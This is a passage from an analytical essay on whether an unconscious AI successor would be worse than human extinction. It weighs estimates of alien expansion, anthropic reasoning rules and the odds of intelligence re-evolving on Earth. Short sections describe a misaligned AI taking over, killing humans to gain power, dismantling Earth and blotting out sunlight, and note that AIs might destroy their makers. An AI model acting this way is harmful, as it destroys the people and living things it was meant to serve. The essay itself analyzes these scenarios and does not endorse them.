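People regularly accept pain for things they value, such as having a child or climbing a mountain, which seems to show that good experiences can make up for bad ones. DiGiovanni answers that many of these goods are valuable partly because they relieve or prevent other suffering. He also points out that evolution would favour creatures that considered their lives worthwhile whatever the balance of pleasure and pain, so our confidence that life is worth living may be weak evidence that it is.

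Critics can explain away the opposite intuition just as easily. We can imagine one person being tortured but not the happiness of a billion galaxies, so the torture may seem to outweigh the happiness only because we can picture it. Neither explanation shows which intuition is right. Also, climbers usually bear the pain of reaching a summit themselves, whereas the beings who suffer in a large civilization may get none of its happiness. A trade-off that someone accepts within her own life doesn't settle whether it is acceptable to impose one on somebody else.

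*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, grants that discussions of humanity's future in space should include suffering risks, but calls Torres's "Hobbesian picture" of that future largely flawed. It warns that taking such pessimism too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing. Machines that keep aliens out for fear of suffering could make the same mistake. If the aliens' lives would be mostly good and happiness counts, keeping them out loses all the value those lives would have had.

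## How much of the reachable universe other civilizations would use

Keeping aliens out could destroy happiness or prevent suffering, and the size of either effect depends on how much space they would have used. Nobody has seen an alien civilization, so every estimate of f combines a model of how civilizations arise and spread with a rule for what to infer from the fact that we exist. People who accept the same astronomy can disagree completely about f if they use different rules.

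### Why an empty sky is weak evidence

The absence of visible alien activity in the sky is decent evidence against old, nearby civilizations that rebuild whole galaxies. Center on Long-Term Risk's 2022 report *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* cites an infrared survey of about 100,000 galaxies that found no civilization using more than 85 percent of its galaxy's starlight. But the survey covered only a tiny fraction of the galaxies in the observable universe.

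We can learn much less from the sky about distant civilizations that expand at close to the speed of light than about slower ones, because there is less time between when we could first see them and when they reach us. If a civilization started expanding a billion light years away, and we ignore the expansion of the universe, its light would first reach us after a billion years. Ships travelling at half the speed of light would arrive a billion years later. At 90 percent of light speed, that gap shrinks to about 110 million years, and at 99 percent to about 10 million. We would see nothing before the light arrived, and once the ships had arrived there may be no room for a species like ours to evolve.

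*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) gives a simple formula for this effect. If expanding civilizations travel at a fraction v of light speed, then a fraction v³ of those whose light has had time to reach us could have reached us themselves. People whose galaxy is still empty could see only the remaining 1 − v³. That remainder is seven eighths at half the speed of light, but only 3 percent at 99 percent of light speed.

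### A model with three numbers

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that we see no aliens to estimate how far away they are. The paper appeared in the *Astrophysical Journal* and is the only peer-reviewed estimate discussed here. In its model, "loud" or "grabby" civilizations appear at random places, expand in every direction at the same speed, visibly change the space they control, and stop only where they meet one another. Three numbers determine the pattern.

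The first is a power, n. The chance that an expanding civilization has begun in a given region by time t grows in proportion to tⁿ, because evolution seems to need several very unlikely steps to produce one. Hanson and colleagues estimate n mainly from the timing of life on Earth, taking 6 as a middle value and considering 3 to 12 plausible. With n at 6, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64, so civilizations are rare for a long time and then many appear within a fairly short period.

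The second number sets how often expanding civilizations appear. Nobody can count them, so Hanson and colleagues treat our own date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. This method works even if we never become an expanding civilization. They compare it to estimating a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, without jumping.

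Hanson and colleagues estimate the third number, the speed of expansion, from the fact that we see no alien civilizations in the sky. In their model, other civilizations already control a third to a half of the universe when an average expanding civilization begins. Most of the visible territories would look much larger than the full Moon. If these territories were growing slowly, we should see some, so speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the empty sky badly. Hanson and colleagues conclude that loud aliens expand at more than half the speed of light.

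With these numbers, loud civilizations control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume today. Each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one of these civilizations in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In the simulations, the civilizations end up filling all of space. If humanity died out, its neighbours would therefore take nearly everything our descendants would have taken.

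The argument depends on humanity having arrived surprisingly early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly two thousand times longer. If planets around those stars can support advanced life, and if evolution needs several unlikely steps, most civilizations should arise long after today. Loud aliens would explain why we are here so soon, because they set a deadline for other civilizations to arise.

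But if planets around long-lived stars are mostly unsuitable for life, the date at which we appeared needs much less explaining. Such planets may suffer from stellar flares, or always have the same side facing their star. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems rule out advanced life only if it has to develop much as it did on Earth. Many planets seem to be covered in ocean, where most of these problems would hardly matter.

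### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

Two hypothetical universes seem equally likely before we consider our own existence. In the sparse universe, only one civilization ever arises, and it finds itself early and apparently alone, as we do. In the crowded universe, a hundred civilizations arise. Ten of them find themselves early and apparently alone, while the other ninety come later or can see neighbours.

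Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the civilizations that actually exist. A random pick is certain to be in our position in the sparse universe, but has only a one in ten chance of being in it in the crowded one. Our position is therefore ten times as likely in the sparse universe, which raises that universe's probability from 50 percent to about 91 percent.

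Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all the civilizations that might have existed. This makes a universe more probable the more civilizations in our position it contains. The crowded universe contains ten and the sparse one contains one, so the crowded universe now has a probability of about 91 percent.

Self-indication favours universes that are about as crowded with civilizations as they can be while still containing many planets like ours. It does not favour even more crowded universes, because if civilizations were common enough for one of them to have filled our galaxy long ago, nobody would be in our position.

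In a preprint, Olson starts by giving equal weight to every order of magnitude for the rate at which expanding civilizations appear. Self-indication then multiplies the weight of each rate by the rate itself, and the fact that nobody has taken our galaxy cuts off the high rates. The remaining plausible values span only about three orders of magnitude, however wide the starting range was. At the average rate, we would expect one civilization to have begun where and when it could have reached us by now.

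Light could have reached us from more places than expanding civilizations could have, so we should also expect to see some civilizations that haven't arrived. The expected number is 1/v³ − 1, where v is their expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the expected number is seven, with an 87.5 percent chance of seeing at least one. At 80 percent of the speed of light, it is about one, and the chance of seeing any falls to about 49 percent. Someone who accepts self-indication and sees no civilizations should conclude that the aliens probably expand fast or are hard to recognize.

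Olson also derives the share of the universe that no civilization ever fills. Suppose a search of the whole sky found no expanding civilizations. By his formula, the expected share would then be about 1 percent if such civilizations travel at 80 percent of the speed of light, 5 percent at half the speed of light, and 86 percent at a tenth. So self-indication leads to a nearly full universe only if fast travel between galaxies is possible. These figures are averages for the whole universe, and the places a civilization from Earth could reach first are likely to be emptier, so f should be somewhat lower than the share of the universe that others fill.

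### Counting only the space we could have had

A simulation posted on a discussion forum in 2019 estimates f more directly. It follows civilizations that expand at 80 percent of the speed of light and keep every galaxy they reach first. Under self-indication, other civilizations take 95 percent of the space that Earth's ships could physically reach before the ships arrive. Without us, others would eventually take about 70 percent of the remainder according to the summary, or 64 percent according to the detailed results. With reasonable changes to the assumptions, that share ranges from roughly 50 to 80 percent.

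The 95 percent doesn't count toward f, which covers only space that a civilization from Earth could have claimed before its rivals. An unconscious successor couldn't take the space those rivals claimed first either, unless it drove them out. The relevant figure is the 64 to 70 percent, and the earlier threefold ratio between the two losses came from a share of 70 percent.

In a more crowded universe, Earth would get less space, and other civilizations would use a larger share of that space (f) if Earth didn't. At the simulation's median rate, Earth's ships would arrive first at only 0.5 percent of the space they could reach. Others would eventually take almost all of that without us, so f is close to 1, but little space is at stake. Emptier universes are less probable under self-indication, but Earth would get far more space in them, so they lower the average share to 64 percent.

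This matters a great deal to anyone who is unsure whether we have neighbours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two cases are equally likely. In the first, we are alone and could get a billion galaxies. In the second, we have neighbours and could get only 10 million, of which they would take 9 million without us. The simple average of f is 0.45. But our expected territory is 505 million galaxies, of which others would use an expected 4.5 million, so the formula should use about 0.009. Someone could therefore be fairly confident that aliens exist and still conclude that extinction and an unconscious successor differ by less than 1 percent of what a good civilization would have achieved, though that difference would still amount to millions of galaxies.

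The stakes depend on how many other civilizations expand, and the Center on Long-Term Risk gives two examples. In a universe that the self-indication assumption especially favors, about 7,000 expanding civilizations appear in each region the size of the observable universe, and a civilization from Earth would end up with around 0.1 percent of the space it could have affected. With about 150 civilizations per region, it would get 31 percent.

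### Acting as if the universe were crowded

A 2025 forum post estimates that f, the share of the reachable universe other civilizations would use, is at least 84 percent, based on a form of evidential decision theory. Under that theory, your choice is partly evidence of what others will choose, and in a large enough universe those others include exact copies of you. Anyone who counts the results of all those choices should give more weight to universes that contain more copies.

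For a person who wants to maximize total welfare, this leads to much the same decisions as self-indication, even if she thinks the universe is probably empty. It gives her a reason to act as if f were high without giving her a reason to believe that it is. This distinction matters because the question is which outcome is worse. She could consistently think the successor would probably take nothing from anyone and still work hard to prevent it, because in the universes where it would take a lot, many copies of her are making the same decision.

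The figure of 84 percent also isn't independent evidence, because the post got it by measuring the area under a curve in one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's graphs. The post's conservative alternative, 64 percent, comes from the 2019 simulation. The main estimate rises to 90 percent if one weights universes only by the number of copies of oneself they contain, as under self-indication, and ignores how much space the copies' descendants would get. Without the extra weight for copies, the post puts the share at no more than 50 percent using the institute's assumptions about how common life is, and no more than 1 percent using the simulation's. A rough allowance for stars that would burn out before another civilization arrived lowers the 84 percent to 79 percent.

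Someone who wants to maximize average welfare instead would reach a different conclusion from the same decision theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk finds that she should give 70 to 94 percent of the weight to the possibility that humanity is alone in the observable universe, depending on how common she initially thought life was.

### Evidence that we may be alone

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that an empty universe shouldn't surprise us. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the enormous number of places where civilizations could arise and the absence of any sign of them. People usually arrive at it by multiplying single best guesses for factors such as the fraction of planets with life and the fraction of those that produce intelligence, which hides how uncertain each guess is.

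"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which the chance that a star has a civilization is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we set each factor to its best guess of 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 10⁴³. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy has no civilizations about 21 percent of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make them extremely rare.

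Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with real estimates. They repeatedly picked a published value for each factor at random and multiplied the values together. This gave a 30 percent chance that we are alone in our galaxy and a 10 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They think researchers have been too confident about several of these factors, especially the origin of life, where they put the uncertainty at 200 orders of magnitude or more. Sandberg and colleagues' own model gives a 38 percent chance that fewer than one other civilization exists in the observable universe today, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk.

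These percentages don't translate directly into f. They cover only civilizations that exist now, so they leave out any that arise in the next ten billion years, and some that do exist may never leave their home planet. They also aren't weighted toward universes with more civilizations in our position. Somebody who accepts self-indication would discount most of the scenarios in which life hardly ever begins, because those scenarios contain so few observers. Ord, one of the paper's three authors, left aliens out of his own framework partly because he thinks we are probably alone.

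Self-sampling can make it even more likely that we are alone. Center on Long-Term Risk tried three starting assumptions, from optimistic to pessimistic about how easily life arises. Under self-indication, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was below 0.1 percent in every case. Under self-sampling, it was 64, 85 and 92 percent respectively when the comparison group was civilizations that have not yet expanded, and slightly higher when the group included all observers.

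This contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who in effect use self-sampling too. The institute says the results differ because Hanson and colleagues switch comparison groups halfway through. When they estimate the number of unlikely steps, they compare us with civilizations on planets that stay habitable about as long as Earth. When they say we are early, they compare us with all civilizations, including any around stars that last for trillions of years. In that larger group, it would be very odd to find ourselves on a short-lived planet if evolution needed many unlikely steps and long-lived planets were suitable for life. Self-sampling therefore counts against that combination of assumptions. Without the combination, we aren't especially early, and we don't need loud aliens to explain when we appeared.

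If astronomers found that planets around long-lived stars could support advanced life, the case for loud aliens would be stronger, even under self-sampling. In one of the institute's calculations, the chance that we are alone falls to 59 percent if we assume that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, and to 40 percent if we also allow that expanding aliens may already be visible but unrecognized.

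### Objections to both rules

The best-known objection to self-indication is the story of the presumptuous philosopher. In Olson's telling, the philosopher is sure that the universe is full of life, relying only on the rule that a universe with more observers is more likely to contain him. He keeps betting on it and goes deeply into debt as experimental evidence against him accumulates.

Olson admits that this is partly true of his own results. His main predictions don't depend on the details of cosmology or the history of planet formation, because the self-indication rule outweighs them. He calls self-indication the "weakest link" in his argument and wouldn't be greatly surprised to learn that a different rule was right.

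Self-sampling has problems of its own. The answer can depend on whom we include in the comparison group, and there is no agreed way to choose it. The method can also give counterintuitive results. If we learned that the early universe was more hostile to life than we had thought, we would be closer to the first possible civilizations, and an estimate that assumes we are typical might then imply more expanding aliens rather than fewer. These problems are reasons not to be very confident in any value of f that depends on one rule alone.

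### Civilizations that stay home, and civilizations that hide

Other civilizations might exist without using much space. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that exponential growth may be unsustainable for intelligent civilizations, as it may be for ours. If that were true of all of them, f would be close to zero however common they were. But there would have to be almost no exceptions. Sandberg and colleagues point out that 99 percent of civilizations destroying themselves would do little to explain an empty sky, and the same goes for civilizations that stop growing. In Hanson and colleagues' model, one expanding civilization per million galaxies is enough to fill the universe.

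Aliens might also expand without being noticed. *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox* lists proposals of this kind, including one that advanced aliens have spread through the galaxy and ignore us because we are too primitive to interest them. Olson mentions "stealth expansion", in which a civilization hides its growth until late in cosmic history to avoid influencing possible competitors. Hanson and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the aliens they model visibly change whatever they control.

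Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that silence might be common because evolution on a cosmic scale may tend to eliminate species that advertise themselves and their homes. Intelligent species might also recognize the danger and choose to be discreet. Widespread silence is somewhat easier to believe because neither explanation requires all the survivors to agree on a policy.

Vinding has also considered aliens who expand quietly and could already hold much of the space we imagine as ours. The probes he imagines holding back younger civilizations could belong to someone else, and we could be one of the civilizations held back. If so, an unconscious successor from Earth might not get far. With f at 1 and b at 0.02, the machines would take 2 percent of what others would have used, and most of the case for ranking them below extinction would disappear. A fight could still do a lot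 of damage, and Kent's predators would have good reason to notice machines that were rebuilding stars.

Quiet aliens could also lower f. If they guard space without using its resources, those resources might go unused after human extinction without a successor, and a successor that took some of them would deprive others of little. There is hardly any evidence about this, because the sky would look the same to us whether or not well-hidden aliens existed.

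### How many of the neighbours would be conscious

All these models count expanding civilizations whether or not their members are conscious, whereas f counts only the resources that conscious beings would use. Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an AI might destroy its makers and then expand. Some neighbouring civilizations could therefore be unconscious successors to species that their own AI destroyed, and taking space from them would not deprive anyone of anything. Soares doubts that most advanced aliens are conscious, even among those that have kept control of their machines.

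The shares in the table are therefore upper limits on f. If other civilizations would take 64 percent of the space and half of that would go to conscious beings, f is 0.32. If those beings would do as well with their share as we would, and the successor would block them from all of it, the ratio between the two losses falls from about 2.8 to 1.5.

| Model or estimate | How it reasons | Share of our reachable resources that other civilizations would take | Status |
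|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues | Self-sampling in effect, with our date as a typical one | Close to 1 | Peer-reviewed |
| Olson | Self-indication, half the speed of light, nothing found in the sky | High, but probably below the 0.95 of the whole universe that others fill | Preprint |
| Forum simulation, 2019 | Self-indication | 0.64 to 0.7, with a range of about 0.5 to 0.8 | Forum estimate |
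| Forum estimate, 2025 | Self-indication | 0.9 | Forum estimate |
| Forum estimate, 2025 | Evidential decision theory, with exact copies | 0.84 or more, or 0.64 on conservative assumptions | Forum estimate |
| Forum estimate, 2025 | No extra weight for copies | At most 0.5 or 0.01, depending on how common life is assumed to be | Forum estimate |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Self-sampling | Zero if we are alone, which has a probability of 64 to 95 percent | Institute report |
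| Sandberg and colleagues | Uncertainty about each factor, with no extra weight for crowded universes | No direct estimate; 10 to 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe today | Preprint |

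## Whether intelligent life would evolve again on Earth

If humans die out and nothing replaces them, Earth keeps its biosphere. Besides aliens, the descendants of some surviving animal might then build spaceships and use the galaxies we leave behind. An unconscious successor would probably prevent this by destroying the biosphere.

### What the machines would do to living things

*If we go extinct due to misaligned AI*, by the pseudonymous writer plex (2024), argues that we cannot count on nature to recover after an AI takeover, as many people take comfort in thinking it would after a nuclear war or runaway global warming. Unlike a nuclear war, a takeover would leave behind machines that could use the sunlight, land and atoms that forests need. Millions of tons of rock and magma lie beneath each square metre of the Earth's surface. Plex suggests that self-replicating factories might mine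 the whole planet and fire the material into space to build structures that collect the Sun's energy. Even if the machines had no use for the rock, such structures would kill nearly everything on the surface if they blocked the sunlight.

An AI with only slight concern for living things might spare them, because doing so would take up very little of the solar system's energy and matter. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light and makes up well under 1 percent of the planets' mass. Many people care about conservation, and an AI might retain some of that concern even if its training had otherwise failed.

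However, an AI that cared even slightly about living things would probably spare some humans too, so humanity wouldn't be extinct. The reply applies to a narrower case, in which machines had to kill humans to take power but had no such reason to kill whales. In the online discussion of this case, guesses at the chance that nature would survive ranged from under 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. Those guesses are about a superintelligence with goals we didn't intend. A successor that stayed small, or had little use for more energy, might leave the oceans alone.

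If the machines take the Earth apart, they prevent any later species from evolving there and so block everything that species would have used. For this part of f, the blocked share b is therefore 1, even if the machines never leave the Solar System. The share could be lower for powerful aliens, who might defend part of their territory.

### How much time is left

The Sun is slowly getting brighter, which will end complex life on Earth long before the Sun dies. As Earth warms, rocks break down chemically at a faster rate, and this removes carbon dioxide from the air. Eventually plants will either run out of carbon dioxide or overheat. In a 1982 estimate, land plants had only another 100 million years, but most later estimates fall between 500 million and 1.3 billion years.

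Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argue that plants could last longer than earlier models predicted. Recent data suggest that the breakdown of rocks, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, depends less on temperature than those models assumed. Plant roots speed up this breakdown by adding carbon dioxide to the soil. As vegetation declines, the process slows, and carbon dioxide in the air can stop falling for a while. Land plants could then survive for up to 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until the heat kills them. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model and got a similar range of 1.35 to 1.87 billion years.

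These limits are for the toughest plants, and an animal capable of building a radio would probably have less time. The highest figures depend on the assumption that some plants can live at an average surface temperature of 65 °C, which would kill any large mammal now alive.

Oxygen might run out sooner as well. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, ran a model of Earth's chemistry and climate about 400,000 times, with each run simulating Earth from 600 million years ago. They continued the 4,787 runs that roughly matched the present into the future. On average, oxygen stayed above 1 percent of today's level for another 1.08 ± 0.14 billion years, and the final drop was abrupt.

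But people need far more oxygen than that. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) estimate in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that we need more than half the present level, based on the highest human settlements, and that open fires need almost 90 percent. A species that couldn't light a fire would have trouble smelting metal. The time available for a new technological species could therefore be well short of a billion years. Even 500 million years, though, is more than seven times as long as the time since the dinosaurs died out.

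### The argument from hard steps

Half a billion years is ample time for intelligence to evolve again if it evolves easily, but almost certainly too short if it typically takes a trillion years. The best-known argument for pessimism starts from a coincidence that the physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983. Intelligent life took about four billion years to appear on Earth, and by current estimates the planet can support complex life for only another one or two billion. Evolution and the aging of stars are different processes, so it is surprising that they take such similar lengths of time.

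If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should have appeared much earlier. If it usually takes far longer than a planet remains habitable, it evolves on very few planets, and tends to appear late on those. Carter concluded that our evolution included at least one hard step, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time".

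Suppose many planets each stay habitable for 6 billion years, and intelligence requires one step that takes 600 billion years on average. About 1 percent of the planets complete it in time. Those that do are about as likely to complete it early as late, so they finish after 3 billion years on average. If intelligence instead requires five such steps in a row, fewer than one planet in a trillion succeeds. The successful ones finish after 5 billion years on average, because all five steps have to fit into the 6 billion years.

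With n hard steps, a successful planet finishes on average after n/(n + 1) of its habitable time. This gives a rough way to estimate the number of steps:

**n ≈ time taken so far / time remaining**

If Earth has been habitable for 4.4 billion years and has 1 billion left, this suggests four or five hard steps. Graham and colleagues point out that having 1.86 billion years left would suggest two or three. One planet is a tiny sample, so the estimate could easily be wrong by several steps. It also doesn't show how hard the steps are. In the example, if each step took 600 trillion years on average, the successful planets would still finish at about the same time, but there would be far fewer of them.

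In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve. They considered four transitions, which were the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They assumed that the average wait for each could be anywhere from roughly the time bacteria take to divide to ten billion billion years, and gave every order of magnitude equal weight. These assumptions alone implied an 18 percent probability that a planet like ours has more than a 1 percent chance of producing intelligence before it becomes uninhabitable. When they added the dates from the fossil record, that probability fell to about 0.03 percent.

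The answer depends heavily on those starting assumptions. The fossil dates count against very short waits, but we can't use them to tell a wait of a trillion years from one of a billion billion, because we would exist only if every step had succeeded. With four transitions, optimists would still have to assume that average waits are no longer than about 4 billion years to get even odds that intelligence has more than a 10 percent chance of evolving in time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that the self-indication assumption would undermine their conclusion, since it favours universes where intelligence evolves often. Someone who uses that assumption to argue that aliens are common should therefore also be more optimistic about a second intelligent species evolving on Earth.

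### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills and colleagues propose that none of the steps was hard. The usual evidence for a hard step is that it seems to have happened only once, and they offer three other explanations for that:

- **Lost evidence.** Other lineages may have made the same step and died out. About 100 million years ago, a kind of amoeba acquired its own photosynthetic structures, independently of the ancestors of plants. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.
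- **An occupied niche.** The first lineage to succeed may outcompete any later ones.
- **Changed conditions.** Early life eventually filled the air with oxygen, which would probably prevent life from starting again in the same way.

Mills and colleagues also explain why humans came so late. Oxygen levels have been reliably high enough for us for only about 400 million years, or 9 percent of the Earth's history. We may have appeared fairly soon after conditions allowed it, in which case hard steps aren't needed to explain Carter's coincidence. Mills and colleagues claim only to offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have disproved it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already added a late rise in oxygen to their own model. This made faster steps more likely, but the model still gave a probability of over 60 percent that the steps are so slow that intelligence had less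 than one chance in a trillion of evolving.

The occupied niche is the most interesting of these explanations when considering whether a second technological species would evolve. Humans may have "pulled up the ladder", as Mills and colleagues put it, by driving relatives such as the Neanderthals to extinction. If so, human extinction would reopen the niche. But the relatives best placed to fill it are already gone, and competition from humans can't explain why no other animal filled it in the hundreds of millions of years before we existed. One may have done so without leaving a trace we can recognize, since even an industrial civilization would be hard to detect after that long, but there is no evidence that this happened.

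### Starting with apes or with microbes

Evolution wouldn't have to repeat most of the difficult steps between a lifeless planet and humans, whatever those steps were. Human extinction without a successor would leave complex cells, sex, nervous systems and large brains in place. A virus that killed only humans would also leave chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated from ours roughly seven million years ago. If a disaster killed every large animal but left small mammals, evolution might have to repeat something like the last 66 million years.

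The prospects are much worse if only microbes survive. Complex cells appeared about two billion years after life did, and humans almost two billion years after that. Evolution might go faster the second time because the air already contains oxygen, but at the original pace the Earth would become uninhabitable before intelligent life evolved.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom wrote that a new intelligent species might evolve in the billion or so years available, but that this is very far from certain. He thought it less likely if the disaster that wiped out humans also killed the great apes, as many such disasters would.

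Intelligent life would not be certain to evolve again even if other apes survived. The ancestors of chimpanzees had the same seven million years as ours and never built a city. Scientific American's *Who Might Replace Us?* reports the writer Alan Weisman's suggestion that baboons might have a reasonable chance, partly because they adapted to the savanna as African forests shrank, as our ancestors did. Living on the savanna may help, but baboons have long done so without developing technology.

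Some traits have evolved many times. Big Think describes sea turtles that repeatedly evolved the same adaptations for eating seagrass, and image-forming eyes have evolved perhaps 40 times. These examples show how easily evolution can repeat itself when many animals benefit from the same trait, but as far as anyone knows, technology has appeared only once.

The chance that a second intelligent species evolves depends on how long the remaining step usually takes. If that step happens at a constant rate with an average wait of T years, the chance that it happens within t years is 1 − e^(−t/T).

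| Average wait (T) | Chance within 500 million years | Chance within 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 million years | 63% | 86% |
| 5 billion years | 10% | 18% |
| 100 billion years | 0.5% | 1% |

MacAskill considered a 90 percent chance that intelligent life would evolve again reasonable. With a billion years left, that chance requires an average wait of about 430 million years. Vertebrates have lived on land for roughly 340 million years and have produced one technological species, so a wait of that length is plausible. But one success is weak evidence that the wait is short, because we could not have observed zero. Even if the average wait were 100 billion years, observers would exist only on the few planets where intelligent life had evolved, so they would all see at least one success.

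If mammals survive, estimates of the chance that intelligent life would evolve again as low as 1 percent and as high as 90 percent are defensible. Someone who thinks we are alone in the reachable universe because intelligence is hard to evolve should lean toward the lower end, unless she believes that all the difficult steps came before mammals.

### What a second species would add

A new intelligent species would also have to survive its own technology. In *Futures Sustainability*, Tonn (2007) argues that human extinction would be preferable only if the chance that such a species evolves, multiplied by the chance that it avoids extinction, were larger than humanity's chance of avoiding extinction. f also depends on the chance that the species would expand into space and the share of our galaxies it could still reach.

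If intelligent life evolved again on Earth, its late start would make little difference to how many galaxies it could reach. Cosmic expansion carries more galaxies out of reach every year, but by a rough calculation, a delay of 300 million years would lose only about 5 percent of the galaxies reachable today.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that no aliens would ever use our region, that a second intelligent species has a 50 percent chance of evolving, and that it would then have a 20 percent chance of surviving and expanding. Allowing for the late start, f is about 0.095. If that species would do half as well as we would have, a successor that destroyed the biosphere and contributed nothing would be worse than human extinction alone by nearly 5 percent of the value of a good human-descended civilization. If the chance of evolving is one in a thousand, the difference falls to about 0.01 percent,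 which is still equivalent to about 300,000 of three billion galaxies.

So f isn't necessarily zero even if we are alone, though a second intelligent species would add much less if aliens would take most of our region anyway.

A species descended from mammals would also be more likely than aliens to be conscious. Most people are confident that apes and monkeys are conscious, and their descendants probably would be too. It is less clear how kind they would be. Tomasik, quoted in the notes to *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, thinks a civilization of bonobos might be more compassionate than ours, but one descended from chimpanzees or killer whales might be much less so.

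### The animals already here

Plain extinction also lets existing animals and their descendants live on, perhaps for another billion years. They hardly affect f, but they are the only conscious beings besides humans that we have good reason to think exist, so the harm or benefit to them doesn't depend on guesses about aliens or future evolution. Anyone who objects to killing animals has a reason to prefer plain extinction even if no intelligent species would follow.

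Whether ending wild animal life would be bad overall depends partly on whether those lives are good. The main argument that they are not starts from how many animals die young. A cod can lay millions of eggs in a year, yet if the population is stable, an average pair leaves only two offspring that survive to breed. Nearly all the others starve, get eaten or otherwise die young. If those deaths are painful and the young have little time to enjoy anything first, suffering could easily outweigh happiness. Someone who accepts this argument, or who has a suffering-focused view, might count the end of the biosphere in the successor's favour.

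Many young animals die as eggs or tiny larvae, which may feel nothing. Being swallowed may take a second, whereas an animal that survives can spend years feeding, resting and playing. Most animals also aren't constantly hungry or afraid. But parasites, disease and cold can cause pain for weeks, and we can't ask the animals whether the good in their lives outweighs the bad.

Theoretical work hasn't settled whether suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used an evolutionary model to argue that it probably does. In 2019 he and Zach Groff corrected the model, and it no longer supports either answer.

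The balance may also differ between kinds of animals. An elephant that reaches adulthood may well have a good life, while a herring that dies in its first week probably doesn't, if it has experiences at all. Small, short-lived animals vastly outnumber elephants, so if we add up welfare across individuals, the total depends mostly on whether insects and newly hatched fish can feel, and how much.
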